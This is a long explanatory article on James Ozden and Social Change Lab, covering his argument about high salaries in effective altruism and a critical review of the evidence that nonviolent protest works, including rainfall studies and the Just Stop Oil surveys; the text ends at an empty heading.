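# James Ozden on whether protest works, and what his research says about campaigns to pause AI

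## James Ozden's career and his argument against high pay in effective altruism

James Ozden (also written Özden) is a former climate and animal-rights organiser who founded Social Change Lab, a UK non-profit that studies the effects of protest and social movements. He writes largely for people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. The choice of charity matters a great deal if Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) are right, in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, that the best charities are hundreds of times more effective than typical ones. Ozden publishes and answers critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main online discussion site.

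Ozden has a master's degree in physics from University College London, according to his Coefficient Giving staff profile, *James Özden*. In 2019 he joined Animal Rebellion, a British group that used civil disobedience against animal farming, and he became its director. He also worked on the strategy team of Extinction Rebellion UK, the climate group. By April 2021 he wanted to measure what such groups achieve, and in *James Özden's Quick takes*, a series of short Forum notes he began that month, he asked for advice on polling about 1,000 people before and after a planned Animal Rebellion action.

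Later that year he went through Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, which helps people start charities. He founded Social Change Lab in November 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Social Change Lab*, a critical profile of the group. The group's first large project asked whether nonviolent protest is cost-effective compared with direct charity work or policy advocacy. This question followed from the case for funding protest that he had begun to make in 2021. The staff review existing studies, interview policymakers and other experts, run opinion polls and estimate cost-effectiveness, then offer the results to campaigners and donors.

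In September 2023 Ozden stepped back to an advisory role at Social Change Lab and became director of philanthropy at Mobius, a family foundation in the San Francisco Bay Area that funds work for farmed animals. Mabli Jones succeeded him as the group's director that month. In March 2024 the group advertised a twelve-month maternity cover for the post, to start in July. Sam Nadel, a former head of policy and advocacy at Oxfam, was director by the spring of 2026 at the latest, as shown by a funding proposal he wrote on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors, while Ozden was still at Mobius. These successors did the group's research on AI campaigning. In May 2026 Ozden moved to the farm animal welfare team at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker.

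### The argument of 2022

In 2022 the movement had more money than ever, much of it expected from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several employers were raising pay. Ozden responded on the Forum with *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, which he labelled quite speculative. He granted that good pay attracts capable people who would otherwise do less useful work, but complained that hardly anyone had discussed the downsides.

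Ozden reasoned that people motivated mainly by altruism will take a job at a moderate salary because the good it does is most of their reward. A higher salary also attracts applicants who care more about money. They need not be selfish, but with them in the pool, an employer who hires the median applicant ends up with someone less altruistic. High pay might also deter some of the most committed people, because they would expect a well-paid job to attract a good candidate anyway and so see less point in taking it.

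Ozden argued that what he called value alignment, meaning sharing the employer's altruistic aims, also matters below the top of an organisation. Many people in the movement thought that an operations manager, for example, could be excellent without it, but he disagreed because nearly everyone in a small organisation makes judgement calls. A less committed researcher may choose the most intellectually stimulating question over the most useful one. A less committed operations manager may hire people with similar priorities, who then hire more people like themselves. Over the years, he argued, the aims of the whole community drift. He compared talented staff to rowers who make a ship go faster, which doesn't help if it is heading to the wrong place. He accepted that people who think advanced AI is close, or that the risk of human extinction is very high, might reasonably give up some alignment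 for speed.

Ozden's evidence for this argument was thin, and he presented it as such. He drew applicant pools as overlapping ovals and said that the diagrams were neither to scale nor realistic. Otherwise, he relied on his own experience. As an activist he had lived for two and a half years on less than the UK minimum wage, at one point about £800 a month, because he thought the work essential. His example shows that a sense of purpose can make up for low pay, at least for some people and for a while. He had also seen two less aligned people disrupt the work of a team of ten so badly that some of its best performers almost left. This shows how much damage a bad fit can do in a small team, but Ozden did not say that a high salary had attracted the two people. The example therefore gives little support to the claim that high pay attracts less aligned people, which is the step of his argument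 that most needs it.

After early comments, he clarified that he was concerned about organisations that regularly pay more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the market rate. He was not asking for low pay, and salaries of around $80,000 did not worry him. He thought everybody should earn enough to cover their own and their dependants' material needs.

Ozden's main remedy was a sliding scale, with salaries capped at 80% of market pay and a lower percentage for better-paid jobs. For a job that would pay $200,000 in the private sector, he suggested that the rate might fall to 60%, giving a salary of $120,000 instead of the $160,000 that a flat 80% rule would allow. He wanted the sliding scale because a flat rule would still pay $400,000 to somebody who could earn $500,000 elsewhere.

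He did not work out the rest of the schedule. If the rate stayed at 80% up to a market salary of $100,000 and then fell in a straight line through his 60% at $200,000, pay would peak at $125,000 for a job with a market salary of $250,000, then fall for more valuable jobs. A workable schedule would have to flatten out. The scale is also much stricter than his underlying concern requires. An employer who pays the market rate for a $140,000 job stays under both of Ozden's danger thresholds but exceeds his ceiling by at least $28,000.

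Ozden was unsure of the numbers, and he saw that exceptions to lower pay could easily become the norm. A foundation that gives away $500 million a year might raise its chief executive's salary from $400,000 to $4 million, an extra cost of $3.6 million. If the better-paid executive allocates the grants just 1% more effectively, the gain is worth $5 million. Ozden accepted this arithmetic but distrusted the way of thinking behind it, because someone who multiplies a minute reduction in extinction risk by an enormous number of future lives can justify almost any salary. His other suggestions were more modest: training budgets and similar perks, more autonomy at work, pay linked to impact, and hiring processes that test harder for altruism.

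### Does low pay select for the right people?

The most searching reply came from a commenter who had worked on surveys led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola. The commenter argued that Ozden was using a low salary as a costly signal that only committed people would be willing to send. That works only if commitment is a single trait, and the surveys suggested at least two: "expansive altruism", a willingness to give up time or money for others, including distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose the option that does the most good even when another has more emotional pull. Many people in the wider charity world would accept a modest salary without having much interest in comparing programmes, while some very careful effective altruists would turn it down.

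Ozden conceded that he had been conflating willingness to work for less with value alignment, and that low pay probably selects for altruism but not for a focus on effectiveness. But he still thought pay was one useful filter among several. He found it hard to believe that many outsiders would apply for jobs in wild animal welfare when they could work on climate change for similar pay. The commenter had the impression that a fair number of applicants have only a shallow understanding of the movement, and that a modest salary does not deter them because their alternative is another non-profit.

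Both of them wanted recruiters to test for commitment directly but thought this would be difficult. Ozden doubted that an interviewer can tell an applicant whose altruism is seven out of ten from one whose altruism is eight, especially once applicants have learned the movement's vocabulary. Another participant thought this partly supported Ozden's position, because if that vocabulary is easy to copy, willingness to accept a lower salary might be useful as separate evidence of commitment.

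Researchers also disagreed about how closely the two traits are related. Caviola's team had reported a correlation of 0.23 among US adults recruited online and called it weak. A second researcher, who put the figure at 0.243, replied that this is decently large by the standards of personality psychology. The same researcher objected more fundamentally to how the team had built its questionnaires, which was partly by keeping the items that best predicted interest in effective altruism. This could make the link look too strong, because both scales may track that interest, or too weak, because they may measure the underlying traits badly. The data are not enough to tell which has happened. An older scale of impartial concern for others, close in meaning to expansive altruism, correlated with effectiveness-focus at 0.39.

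Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 6% for 0.243 and about 15% for 0.39. Even at the higher figure, an employer who knows that somebody is generous doesn't learn much about whether they care which charity works best. Among 96 New York University students, the correlation was only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. None of these surveys measured willingness to accept lower pay, so they bear only indirectly on Ozden's argument, but his concession still looks right.

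### Above or below the market

Another reader asked how many EA employers paid more than the private sector, and Ozden responded with a list of job adverts. The careers charity 80,000 Hours was offering £58,400 for an operations specialist with one year's experience, while a friend of his with two or three years in project management at a City of London law firm earned £40,000 to £50,000. An EA office in New York advertised for an office manager at $85,000 to $100,000, against a typical salary of about $55,000 on the jobs site Glassdoor. Even the bottom of that range was about 155% of the Glassdoor figure, well over his 120% threshold. But both jobs paid far less than $150,000, so his two definitions of a high salary cover quite different jobs. The examples he could find were mostly junior roles.

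A commenter with experience of hiring in the movement thought salaries should be compared with what the same person could earn elsewhere, not with pay for the same job title. The commenter said EA organisations look for operations staff who can follow the intellectual debates and rise to other roles, and that such people often have offers from technology companies, consultancies or finance. The commenter judged that, compared this way, EA jobs usually pay slightly less. Another said that many people had taken pay cuts of well over 70%. Ozden corrected his wording in response, but still said he had met a reasonable number of people early in their careers in the UK for whom an EA job was about the best-paid option available. The hiring commenter agreed that junior operations staff in the UK had been getting high offers. One reader asked for annual anonymous salary statistics, which would have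 been better evidence than adverts and recollections.

Another objection was that some committed people support children, ageing parents or a partner who cannot work, and cannot afford a pay cut however much they care. Ozden agreed and said that people with such needs should be paid more. A reader replied that employers in the US, and probably in Europe, are generally not allowed to base pay on family circumstances. If so, employers cannot make the exception Ozden proposed, and one that wants to keep these people has to raise the salary for everyone in the same job. Another reader, who wanted to afford a house and a family while working nearly every waking hour, thought the whole attitude to pay was biased against people over 25 and explained the movement's shortage of experienced managers.

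### The Zambian health workers

The best evidence in the discussion was a field experiment from outside the movement, whose abstract a commenter posted. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested something close to Ozden's hypothesis. In 2010 the government of Zambia created a new civil service post, the community health assistant, and set out to recruit two for each of 167 rural communities. Charities and religious groups had previously provided this care, often through volunteers. Officials shared Ozden's fear, and the health ministry's director of human resources wondered whether people who saw themselves as civil servants would stay connected to the community.

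The researchers used different recruitment posters in different districts. Some appealed to people who wanted to serve their community, and others advertised skills and a career, with a path to better-paid jobs such as nurse or doctor. The application requirements were the same. All the recruits then received identical information about careers and trained together for a year, so that later differences in their work would come from who had applied and not from what they hoped to gain on the job.

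The results supported the first step of Ozden's argument. The career poster drew applicants who were, on average, more talented but less prosocial, meaning less motivated by the good of others. But the most talented applicants were equally prosocial under both posters, and the selection panels gave talent a lot of weight. The people hired in the career districts were therefore more able and just as altruistic. They also made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%.

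Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what talented people give up to take the job. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the job is worth 100 to anyone who takes it, plus up to 50 depending on how much the person cares about the patients. Someone who could get 150 elsewhere will apply only if they care the full 50. If career prospects raise the job's basic worth to 130, the same person will apply even if they care only 20, which is the effect Ozden feared. But the job now also attracts people who could get 180 elsewhere, and only if they care the full 50, so the top of the pool is more talented than before and no less altruistic.

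This addresses the weak point in Ozden's diagrams. He assumed that the employer hires the median applicant, and he plotted altruism against financial motivation with no axis for talent, an omission another commenter had noticed. His trade-off does apply to an employer who picks at random from the pool, but it may not apply to one who picks the most talented applicants.

The experiment varied career prospects, though, and the posters did not mention pay. The studies of pay that Ashraf and colleagues cite had mixed results. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that higher civil service salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were no less prosocial. Deserranno found that the expectation of higher earnings discouraged prosocial candidates from applying for a job at a non-governmental organisation, which is more like an EA employer than the civil service is. The Zambian panels also did not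 look for anything like a focus on effectiveness.

The explanation also has a limit, because it depends on the best applicants having better-paid jobs to turn down. If the invented job paid 190, someone who could get 180 elsewhere would apply without caring about the patients at all. So the explanation stops being reassuring roughly where Ozden drew his 120% line, provided that "market rate" means what the particular person could earn elsewhere and not what the job title usually pays. On that reading, his worry has little force for a software engineer who takes a large pay cut to join an EA organisation, but some force for a new graduate whose EA offer is the best they have. The dispute in the comments about whether EA employers pay above the market is therefore closer to the main issue than it first appeared.

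### Pay and money since 2022

FTX collapsed in November 2022 and turned out to be a fraud. The money it had promised disappeared, and people in the movement started talking about frugality again. The salaries in Ozden's own job adverts have not exceeded the levels at which he proposed to start worrying. According to his notes, Social Change Lab offered £48,000 to £55,000 for a new director in 2023, and Mobius offered $70,000 to $120,000 for his successor in March 2026, with more possible for an exceptional candidate.

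In May 2026, *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (abrahamrowe, 2026) described daily talk of coming money from the AI company Anthropic and a feeling that standards were slipping as they had in the FTX period. The writer, who was leaving a job to start a charity, reported offers of work that paid vastly more than they needed and had no clear benefit to the world. The piece describes one person's experience and gives no figures on what employers pay.

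Ozden replied the same day that he felt very similarly. He thought a growing number of people and organisations were "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to get funding, and he disliked having to question their motives. He still worried that generous pay would weaken the movement's commitment, but he was also very happy that it could now afford to pay for great people. abrahamrowe also had no rule for setting salaries, and said that the default answer, to pay people enough to save for retirement and raise a family, "just collapses" when a charity has to compete with the market. The problem is worst in AI, where non-profits bid against AI companies for the same staff.

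## The case for funding protest and the published studies behind it

Ozden (2021), in *A case for nonviolent protest*, argued that effective altruists had overlooked one of the main ways societies change. He published the paper in November 2021, the month he founded Social Change Lab, and warned readers that his work for Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion had probably biased him. He wanted donors to pay for research, and perhaps for the launch of protest groups less than a year or two old. He did not want them to support large existing movements, or to move £1 million or more of EA money into protest.

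Ozden organised his argument for funding protest around three questions effective altruists often ask about a cause: how important, tractable (how easily extra work makes a difference) and neglected it is. On importance, he cited a randomised experiment by Bugden (2020) with 1,421 people in the US. Descriptions of peaceful climate marches and of civil disobedience both raised overall support for the protesters' cause, and neither reduced support among Republicans. Wouters and Walgrave (2017) had found that news of a protest moved Belgian politicians towards the protesters' position, especially if the protest was large and its message unified. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth had found that nonviolent movements almost never failed once more than 3.5% of the population actively took part, but most of her cases were attempts to bring down governments. Ozden also listed famous victories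 such as votes for women and Indian independence, though in 2025 he warned against cherry-picking history.

Ozden based his argument that protest is tractable mostly on experience. He thought six to eight committed people working full time for a year could prepare a movement for launch with less than £100,000. Few foundations pay for this stage, so he considered it neglected. A movement that takes off can then raise money from the public, as the Sunrise Movement, a US climate group, did when its annual income grew from $50,000 to $15 million in four years. Ozden named AI safety as a cause where it might help to start a movement before one arose by itself. But he had spent no more than 20 minutes on his list of suitable causes, and four months later Ozden and Glover still described protest about existential risks as a more speculative possibility in *Initial research on social movements &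 protest* (2022).

### Extinction Rebellion's carbon savings

The paper's main example was Extinction Rebellion UK from its launch in July 2018 to May 2019, a period in which it spent £503,513. Ozden used three methods to estimate how many tonnes of greenhouse gases (in carbon dioxide equivalent) the group had averted per pound. He compared the results with an estimate for the Clean Air Task Force, a policy group that effective altruists often recommend to climate donors.

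| Route | Assumed role of Extinction Rebellion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councils aim for net zero by 2030 instead of 2050 | 10–50% of the credit | 0.2 | 31 | 340 |
| UK adopts a target of a 78% cut by 2035 | 1–10% of the credit | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| UK sets its 2050 net-zero target earlier | Without the group, a 5% chance of missing 2050 by two years | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Clean Air Task Force, for comparison | | 0.31 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

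The three middle figures average about 13 tonnes per pound, or 12 times the figure for the Clean Air Task Force. (Ozden's summary gives 16 tonnes, but 13 fits both his table and his multiple.) Ozden put the range for that multiple at 0.4 to 32, which comes from dividing Extinction Rebellion's low estimate by the charity's low estimate, and high by high. But Extinction Rebellion could have done badly while the charity did well, or the reverse, and those combinations give multiples from about 0.03 to 400. A proper interval would be wider than Ozden's range but narrower than this one.

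The council route accounts for 80% of the total. For its middle estimate, Ozden assumed that 90 councils would reach net zero ten years early and gave Extinction Rebellion 30% of the credit. Councils directly control only 2–5% of the emissions in their areas, though they strongly influence another third. Without this route, Extinction Rebellion's advantage over the Clean Air Task Force falls from 12 times to about 3.5 times.

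The result also depends on the shares of credit given to Extinction Rebellion, which are Ozden's own judgements. In their favour, no council had declared a climate emergency before the group launched, and its local branches lobbied councils for early targets. Two civil servants told him that the group had made government climate policy more ambitious. After the April 2019 protests, one government department commissioned an internal report on how hard it would be to reach net zero by 2025, which was the group's demand. But Greta Thunberg's school strikes began in August 2018, and UN climate scientists issued a stark warning that October. One reader suggested that Extinction Rebellion had benefited from a rise in public concern. Ozden replied that the group had helped to cause the rise, but the timing of events cannot show how much it contributed.

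Another reader pointed out that he was comparing an average effect with a marginal one. The average effect of all the money Extinction Rebellion spent may be much larger than the effect of one more pound, which is what matters to a donor. Ozden had ended his analysis in May 2019 because he thought extra donations achieved little after that, but this only partly answers the objection. He also left out the value of the volunteers' time, which understates the group's costs. He told critics that the estimate was good enough to justify more research, but not to justify giving tens of millions to protest groups.

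Social Change Lab published a lower estimate in 2022, with a median of 8 tonnes per pound and a range of 0.1 to 71, and described it as its most uncertain finding. The median is still about seven times the earlier figure for the Clean Air Task Force.

### Paying for the failures

Extinction Rebellion is also an example chosen for its success. Ozden accepts that most protest movements achieve little, and his case for funding them depends on a few achieving enough to justify the cost of the rest. In *How effective are protests?*, he compared this to venture capital, where investors back many companies hoping that one or two will become enormous.

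Whether such a portfolio is worth funding depends on the odds of success, which Ozden once guessed at in reply to a reader. He gave a new group a 0.1–1% chance of reaching the scale of Extinction Rebellion and about a 10% chance of doing as well as Animal Rebellion, which he rated 1–10% as successful as Extinction Rebellion. By those guesses, an average launch would achieve between 0.2% and 2% of what Extinction Rebellion did. At 13 tonnes per pound, Extinction Rebellion averted about 6.5 million tonnes in total. A £100,000 launch would therefore avert 13,000 to 130,000 tonnes on average, or 0.13 to 1.3 tonnes per pound, compared with 1.09 for the Clean Air Task Force.

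These figures multiply one guess by another, but they remove the twelvefold advantage. A donor who backed new groups at random would at best do slightly better than one who gave to the Clean Air Task Force, and might do only an eighth as well. With the later estimate of 8 tonnes, even the best case is worse than giving to the Task Force. The argument for a portfolio therefore holds only if somebody can pick likely winners in advance.

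Ozden did not think that anyone could do this reliably yet. In April 2022 he had made his case to philanthropists in the Stanford Social Innovation Review article *Protest Movements Could Be More Effective Than the Best Charities*, noting that Greenpeace International's income was about a hundred times that of Extinction Rebellion's global organisation. He then cautioned in his newsletter that a group that receives less money is not necessarily short of it, and he hesitated to recommend any particular movement. He preferred to fund training, incubators and research.

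In a companion report, *What makes a protest movement successful?* (2023), Ozden and his colleague Sam Glover found the most evidence that nonviolence and large numbers help. They found weaker evidence for diverse participants and for a nonviolent "radical flank", a more radical wing whose actions can change support for the moderates. They found very little evidence that it matters whether the same committed people keep turning up. In an earlier draft, they also warned that political conditions might outweigh anything a movement does. Most of this is of limited use to an early donor, because a group that has not launched has no turnout to measure.

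### The 2022 literature review

In July 2022, Social Change Lab published the results of its first six months of research. *Protest movements*, by Ozden and Glover, combined a literature review, the group's polls and interviews, and a case study of Extinction Rebellion. It focused on movements with at least 1,000 active participants in North America and Western Europe. Some of the policymakers interviewed thought most protest movements have little effect, but credited a few with real changes to British policy on climate and animal welfare.

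In the literature review, Ozden and Glover rated their confidence in each finding by the number of sound studies that supported it: strong for seven or more, medium for three to six, and low for two or fewer or for mixed results. They had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects and can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe. They had medium confidence that movements can shift votes by 2–5%, shift public opinion by up to 10% and change what people talk about. They had low confidence about effects on policy, where the evidence was mixed. Their confidence was also low for policymakers' beliefs, long-term effects and the Global South, where there was little evidence.

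A commenter on *Protest movements: how effective are they?*, the Forum summary of the report, objected that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find an effect by chance, and the report's counting rule would call that strong evidence. Ozden replied that he and Glover had looked at the proportion of studies in favour and had not left out negative results. All five studies on voting had found an effect in at least some settings. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0003%, but the correct figure is about 0.00003%.

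But that calculation assumes that researchers publish their studies whatever they find. It also counts a study of 30 European countries that found a relationship between protest and votes in Western Europe but not overall. Researchers who check enough subgroups will usually find an effect in one of them. The commenter trusted the work somewhat more after the exchange, but still thought its conclusions were overconfident.

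### Using rain to isolate the effect of a protest

Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who publishes research on his own website, later checked the review in much more detail. Most studies of protest compare places that had protests with places that did not. That comparison cannot show whether the protests raised support or existing support led to the protests, and Dickens doubted that statistical adjustment could fix this. He also set aside laboratory experiments, because people may not behave in life as they do in a survey. He kept only natural experiments, which rely on a chance event instead of random assignment. In most of these, the event was rain.

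Madestam and colleagues (2013) used this method to study the Tea Party, a conservative American movement whose supporters held protests across the US on 15 April 2009. They compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it did not, adjusting for each county's usual April rainfall. Rain keeps some people at home, so the wet counties had smaller protests for a reason unrelated to their politics. If those counties later voted differently from the dry ones, the difference in protest size is the likely cause.

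Rain on the day of the protests reduced the later Republican vote by 1.04 percentage points of the population. It did not increase the Democratic share, so the protests seem to have brought out people who already leaned Republican rather than converted opponents. This fits the conclusion of a later academic review, *When Are Social Protests Effective?* (Shuman and colleagues, 2024), that nonviolent protest works by mobilising sympathisers.

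Wet counties might differ from dry ones in some other way, so Madestam and colleagues ran two checks. They first found that rain in April 2009 did not "predict" votes in 2008, before the protests took place. They then ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis for 627 dates without a protest. Rain on the day of the protests had a larger effect than rain on almost all of those dates.

A second problem is that neighbouring counties share their weather, so 2,758 counties provide less information than 2,758 independent experiments would. The researchers corrected for this, and the placebo tests also suggest that the correction mostly worked but left the evidence looking slightly stronger than it is.

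Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970. They found that rain that day predicted weaker support for environmental protection in surveys from 1977 onwards, and more birth defects in the 1980s. Rain on other days predicted neither.

The study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed the same kind of test. Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) repeated their analysis for nine periods without major protests and found a statistically significant effect in six. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, seemed to change votes almost as much as rain during them. The researchers suggested that a wet spring is often followed by a wet June. Dickens thought this possible but was not convinced, and left the study out of his main analysis.

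Dickens also corrected a number that Ozden and Glover had taken from the paper. They had written that the Democratic vote share rose by 5.6 points for each extra 1% of the population that protested. Dickens found 3.3, but he had only a version revised in 2025, and 5.6 may be the figure from the 2021 version.

Most of the review's evidence about votes did not meet Dickens's standard. He rejected two of the five studies, including the European one, as purely observational. In a third, Wasow (2020) had used rain only to study violent civil rights protests, and had compared similar counties to study nonviolent ones. Ozden and Glover wrote that this matching could mimic an experiment, but Dickens disagreed because protests may have been more likely in counties that were already shifting. With the Black Lives Matter study also excluded, only the Tea Party study remained. Two newer studies, the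 Earth Day study and one by Larreboure and González (2021) on the 2017 Women's March, then partly restored support for the finding.

### Dickens's pooled estimate

Dickens combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found that nonviolent protest raised support by 1.59 percentage points on average. This average combines different measures of support. For the Tea Party, the measure is the Republican vote share, and for the Women's March, it is the share of votes that went to women. The Earth Day study did not measure votes, so Dickens used an opinion measure as a proxy.

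Researchers are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so Dickens also tested how such unpublished studies might change his result. For each real result, he added an imaginary one with equal precision and an effect of zero, and the average fell from 1.59 to 0.80. Adding a zero for every result tends to cut the average roughly in half, so the drop is less informative than the p-value of the remaining effect, which was 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Dickens meant this to be a harsh test, and he concluded that his result was neither robust to missing studies nor especially vulnerable to them.

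The result also depends on excluding violent protests. Wasow's rainfall analysis found that violent protests in the 1960s reduced Democratic support among white voters by about 5.6 points. When Dickens added this estimate to the pool, the average fell to 1.06 and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. He defended treating violent and nonviolent protest separately, arguing that other research also finds that violence backfires. This seems reasonable, but it means the evidence supports a claim only about nonviolent protest.

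He was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts. He thought the summary claims in the 2022 review were sound, although "medium" might be a fairer grade than "strong" for the best-supported ones. His main criticism was that Ozden and Glover too readily treated correlations as effects when they described individual studies.

He may have been generous in considering Ozden and Glover's 2–5% shift in votes a fair optimistic expectation. He compared it with a range of about 1.6 to 5.5 points in the natural experiments, but the top of that range comes from the backlash against violence. The two voting results he kept for nonviolent protest were 1.55 points, which is below Ozden and Glover's range, and 2.48 points, which is near the bottom of it. However, some people protest in the rain, so comparing wet and dry counties understates what a protest achieves.

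Dickens disclosed that he had donated in 2024 to PauseAI US, which organises protests for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, and that he would prefer to find that protests work. He did not pre-register his analysis, that is, publish his plan before he began, and he changed his methods several times. He listed those changes and published his code, so readers can check whether his choices favoured the answer he wanted. At least one choice worked against that answer, because excluding the Black Lives Matter study lowered the pooled effect on votes slightly, from 1.71 to 1.59.

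The limit he stressed most is that all these protests were large, nationwide and American. They had to be nationwide because the method compares counties across the country. A cause that can draw crowds in hundreds of places at once already has wide support, and Dickens thought protests for more radical demands might be more likely to backfire. The rainfall studies therefore provide little guidance on the groups Ozden most wanted donors to consider, which are new, small and often devoted to little-known causes.

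## Surveys before and after Just Stop Oil's protests

Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that demanded an end to new oil and gas projects, often used a few activists to disrupt many people. From February 2022 its members blocked oil depots and motorways, stopped sports events and threw soup at a painting. In a YouGov poll, 78% of the British public thought disruptive protest hinders the cause, and Ozden set out to test whether they were right.

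Earlier research gave good reason to fear a backlash. For *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people gave less support to movements that used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five of them, people also supported the movement's central cause less. But Social Change Lab also drew on the sociologist Herbert Haines, who had studied 1960s donations to US civil rights groups and argued that the more radical black organisations had led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. He called this a radical flank effect, which is positive if the moderates gain support and negative if they lose it.

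These findings are compatible. A disruptive group can make itself hated, win sympathy for its moderate allies and leave support for the cause unchanged, all at the same time, so a researcher's conclusion can depend on which of the three they measure.

### Three surveys in spring 2022

In April 2022, Just Stop Oil blockaded refineries and oil depots while Extinction Rebellion held its own protests. Social Change Lab commissioned YouGov to survey about 2,000 people on 29 March, before the protests, and new samples of the same size on 9 April and 19 April. Social Change Lab reported the results in *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss of public support*.

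By 19 April, 63% of respondents said they knew of the protests, while 18% supported them and 56% opposed them. But support for the policies Just Stop Oil wanted did not fall. It averaged 4.61 on a seven-point scale before the protests and 4.67 after them, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.05 points to a rise of about 0.15, so a sizeable backlash in those three weeks is unlikely. Concern about climate change did not change either.

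The team also asked how likely people were to take six kinds of action in the next year, and the average rose by 0.07 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.02, but testing several outcomes makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this raised it to 0.09, above the 0.05 threshold. People said they were more likely to talk to friends and family, contact their MP or attend a legal march, but not to volunteer, donate or join civil disobedience. The team called the evidence weak and estimated that the share of people willing to act had risen from 8.7% to 11.3%, an increase of 1.7 million people.

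Ozden was less careful with these numbers in his December 2022 Waging Nonviolence article, *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it*. He put the rise at 1.7 percentage points and 2.3 million people. These figures are inconsistent, because 1.7% of the UK population is only a little over 1.1 million.

Other events could also have caused the change. UN climate scientists published a major report on 4 April, and the government published an energy strategy two days later. The team replied that only willingness to contact an MP had risen significantly by 9 April, and that most of the other changes came later, when the protests were the main climate news. This timing is suggestive, but the argument depends on which of several small changes happened to reach statistical significance, and in which fortnight.

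One reader asked whether a few days was long enough for a backlash to appear, and the team accepted that it would have missed a backlash that came weeks later. Another suggested checking whether opinions had changed most among people who had heard most about Just Stop Oil. The team had rejected that analysis as biased, because people who notice climate protests tend to care about the climate already.

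### The M25 study

Surveying the same people twice reduces this bias because researchers can compare each person's earlier and later answers. Just Stop Oil had told Social Change Lab in advance that it would block the M25, the motorway around London, from 7 to 11 November 2022. Activists climbed the gantries over the road, often only one or two to a gantry. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on 4 November and reached 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November (Ozden and Ostarek, 2023, *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling*). Ozden's colleague Markus Ostarek did the analysis, and the team pre-registered its plan.

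The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a charity that uses petitions, legal challenges and community organising. In the questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, respondents rated how much they had heard about each group's campaigns on a four-point scale and answered the other questions on seven-point scales. The survey measured identification by agreement with one statement, "I feel similar to Friends of the Earth activists", and support by combining ratings of the charity's activists, goals and activities. The policy questions covered new fossil fuel exploration, new oil and gas licences, and a home insulation programme.

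Social Change Lab then tested whether the people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had risen most were also the people whose other answers had changed most. These are the results it reported in 2022:

| Measure | Before | After | Change associated with one extra point of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil (1–4) | 2.71 | 2.92 | |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth (1–7) | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = 0.004) |
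| Support for Friends of the Earth (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies (1–7) | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = 0.19) |

If the link is causal, this is a small positive radical flank effect. Awareness rose by 0.21 points on average. Multiplying that by 0.14 gives 0.03 points of extra identification, out of a total rise of 0.08, and the same calculation for support gives 0.02 out of 0.06. Just Stop Oil would then explain about a third of the charity's gains. The team's estimate that Friends of the Earth gained the support of 1.75 million people is based on the whole rise, including the part not linked to Just Stop Oil.

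The rest may have come from COP27, the UN climate summit, which opened on 6 November and ran until after most people had answered the second survey. The team thought the summit had probably caused the large rise in support for climate policies. It argued that the summit could not also explain the radical flank result, because people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil warmed to Friends of the Earth but not to climate policies. This is a good argument against climate news in general being responsible, but it does less to rule out the possibility that some people had simply started to notice campaign groups that fortnight, including these two.

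A control group of people who had not heard about the blockade would have helped, but one would have been almost impossible to find in a country where 92% claimed to know of Just Stop Oil. The two surveys were only 10 to 15 days apart, so they could not show whether the effect lasted. The questionnaire may also have created some of the contrast, because it introduced the two groups one after the other, with photographs, and described one as blocking roads and the other as using petitions.

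A grantmaker commenting on the Forum post about the study thought 92% was implausibly high. He suspected that people who like to appear well informed would claim both to know Just Stop Oil and to support Friends of the Earth. Ozden agreed that the figure was inflated, since about 60% of respondents had claimed some awareness of People for Climate Justice, a group invented for the survey. But he was confident that respondents understood how disruptive Just Stop Oil was, because the survey had told them.

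That reply addresses what people knew about the group, but not whether their claimed awareness reflects anything they saw on the news. The invented group allows a placebo test. If people who claimed to know more about the invented group in the second survey also warmed to Friends of the Earth, the main result would look like an artefact of how people answer surveys.

The same reader wondered whether people would do anything differently. The team had found no link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and willingness to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petition or attend its events. Ozden accepted this limit but thought a change in stated support could still be a useful signal to politicians.

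There were also signs of polarisation. People more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policies less if they identified little with Friends of the Earth, and more if they identified strongly with the charity. This difference was clear when the team compared overall levels of awareness (p < 0.001), but that comparison cannot establish causation. When the team compared changes over the fortnight, which is the better test, the difference was too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.14).

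An academic version of the study appeared in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. Sam Nadel, by then interim director of Social Change Lab, summarised it a year later in a Big Issue article, *Just Stop Oil may be reviled*. He wrote that awareness of a protest had made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a stronger causal claim than the study's design allows. He also wrote that people exposed to the protests were more likely to volunteer, donate or contact their MP. The 2022 reports support only the claim about contacting MPs, and only weakly.

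### Experiments with a control group

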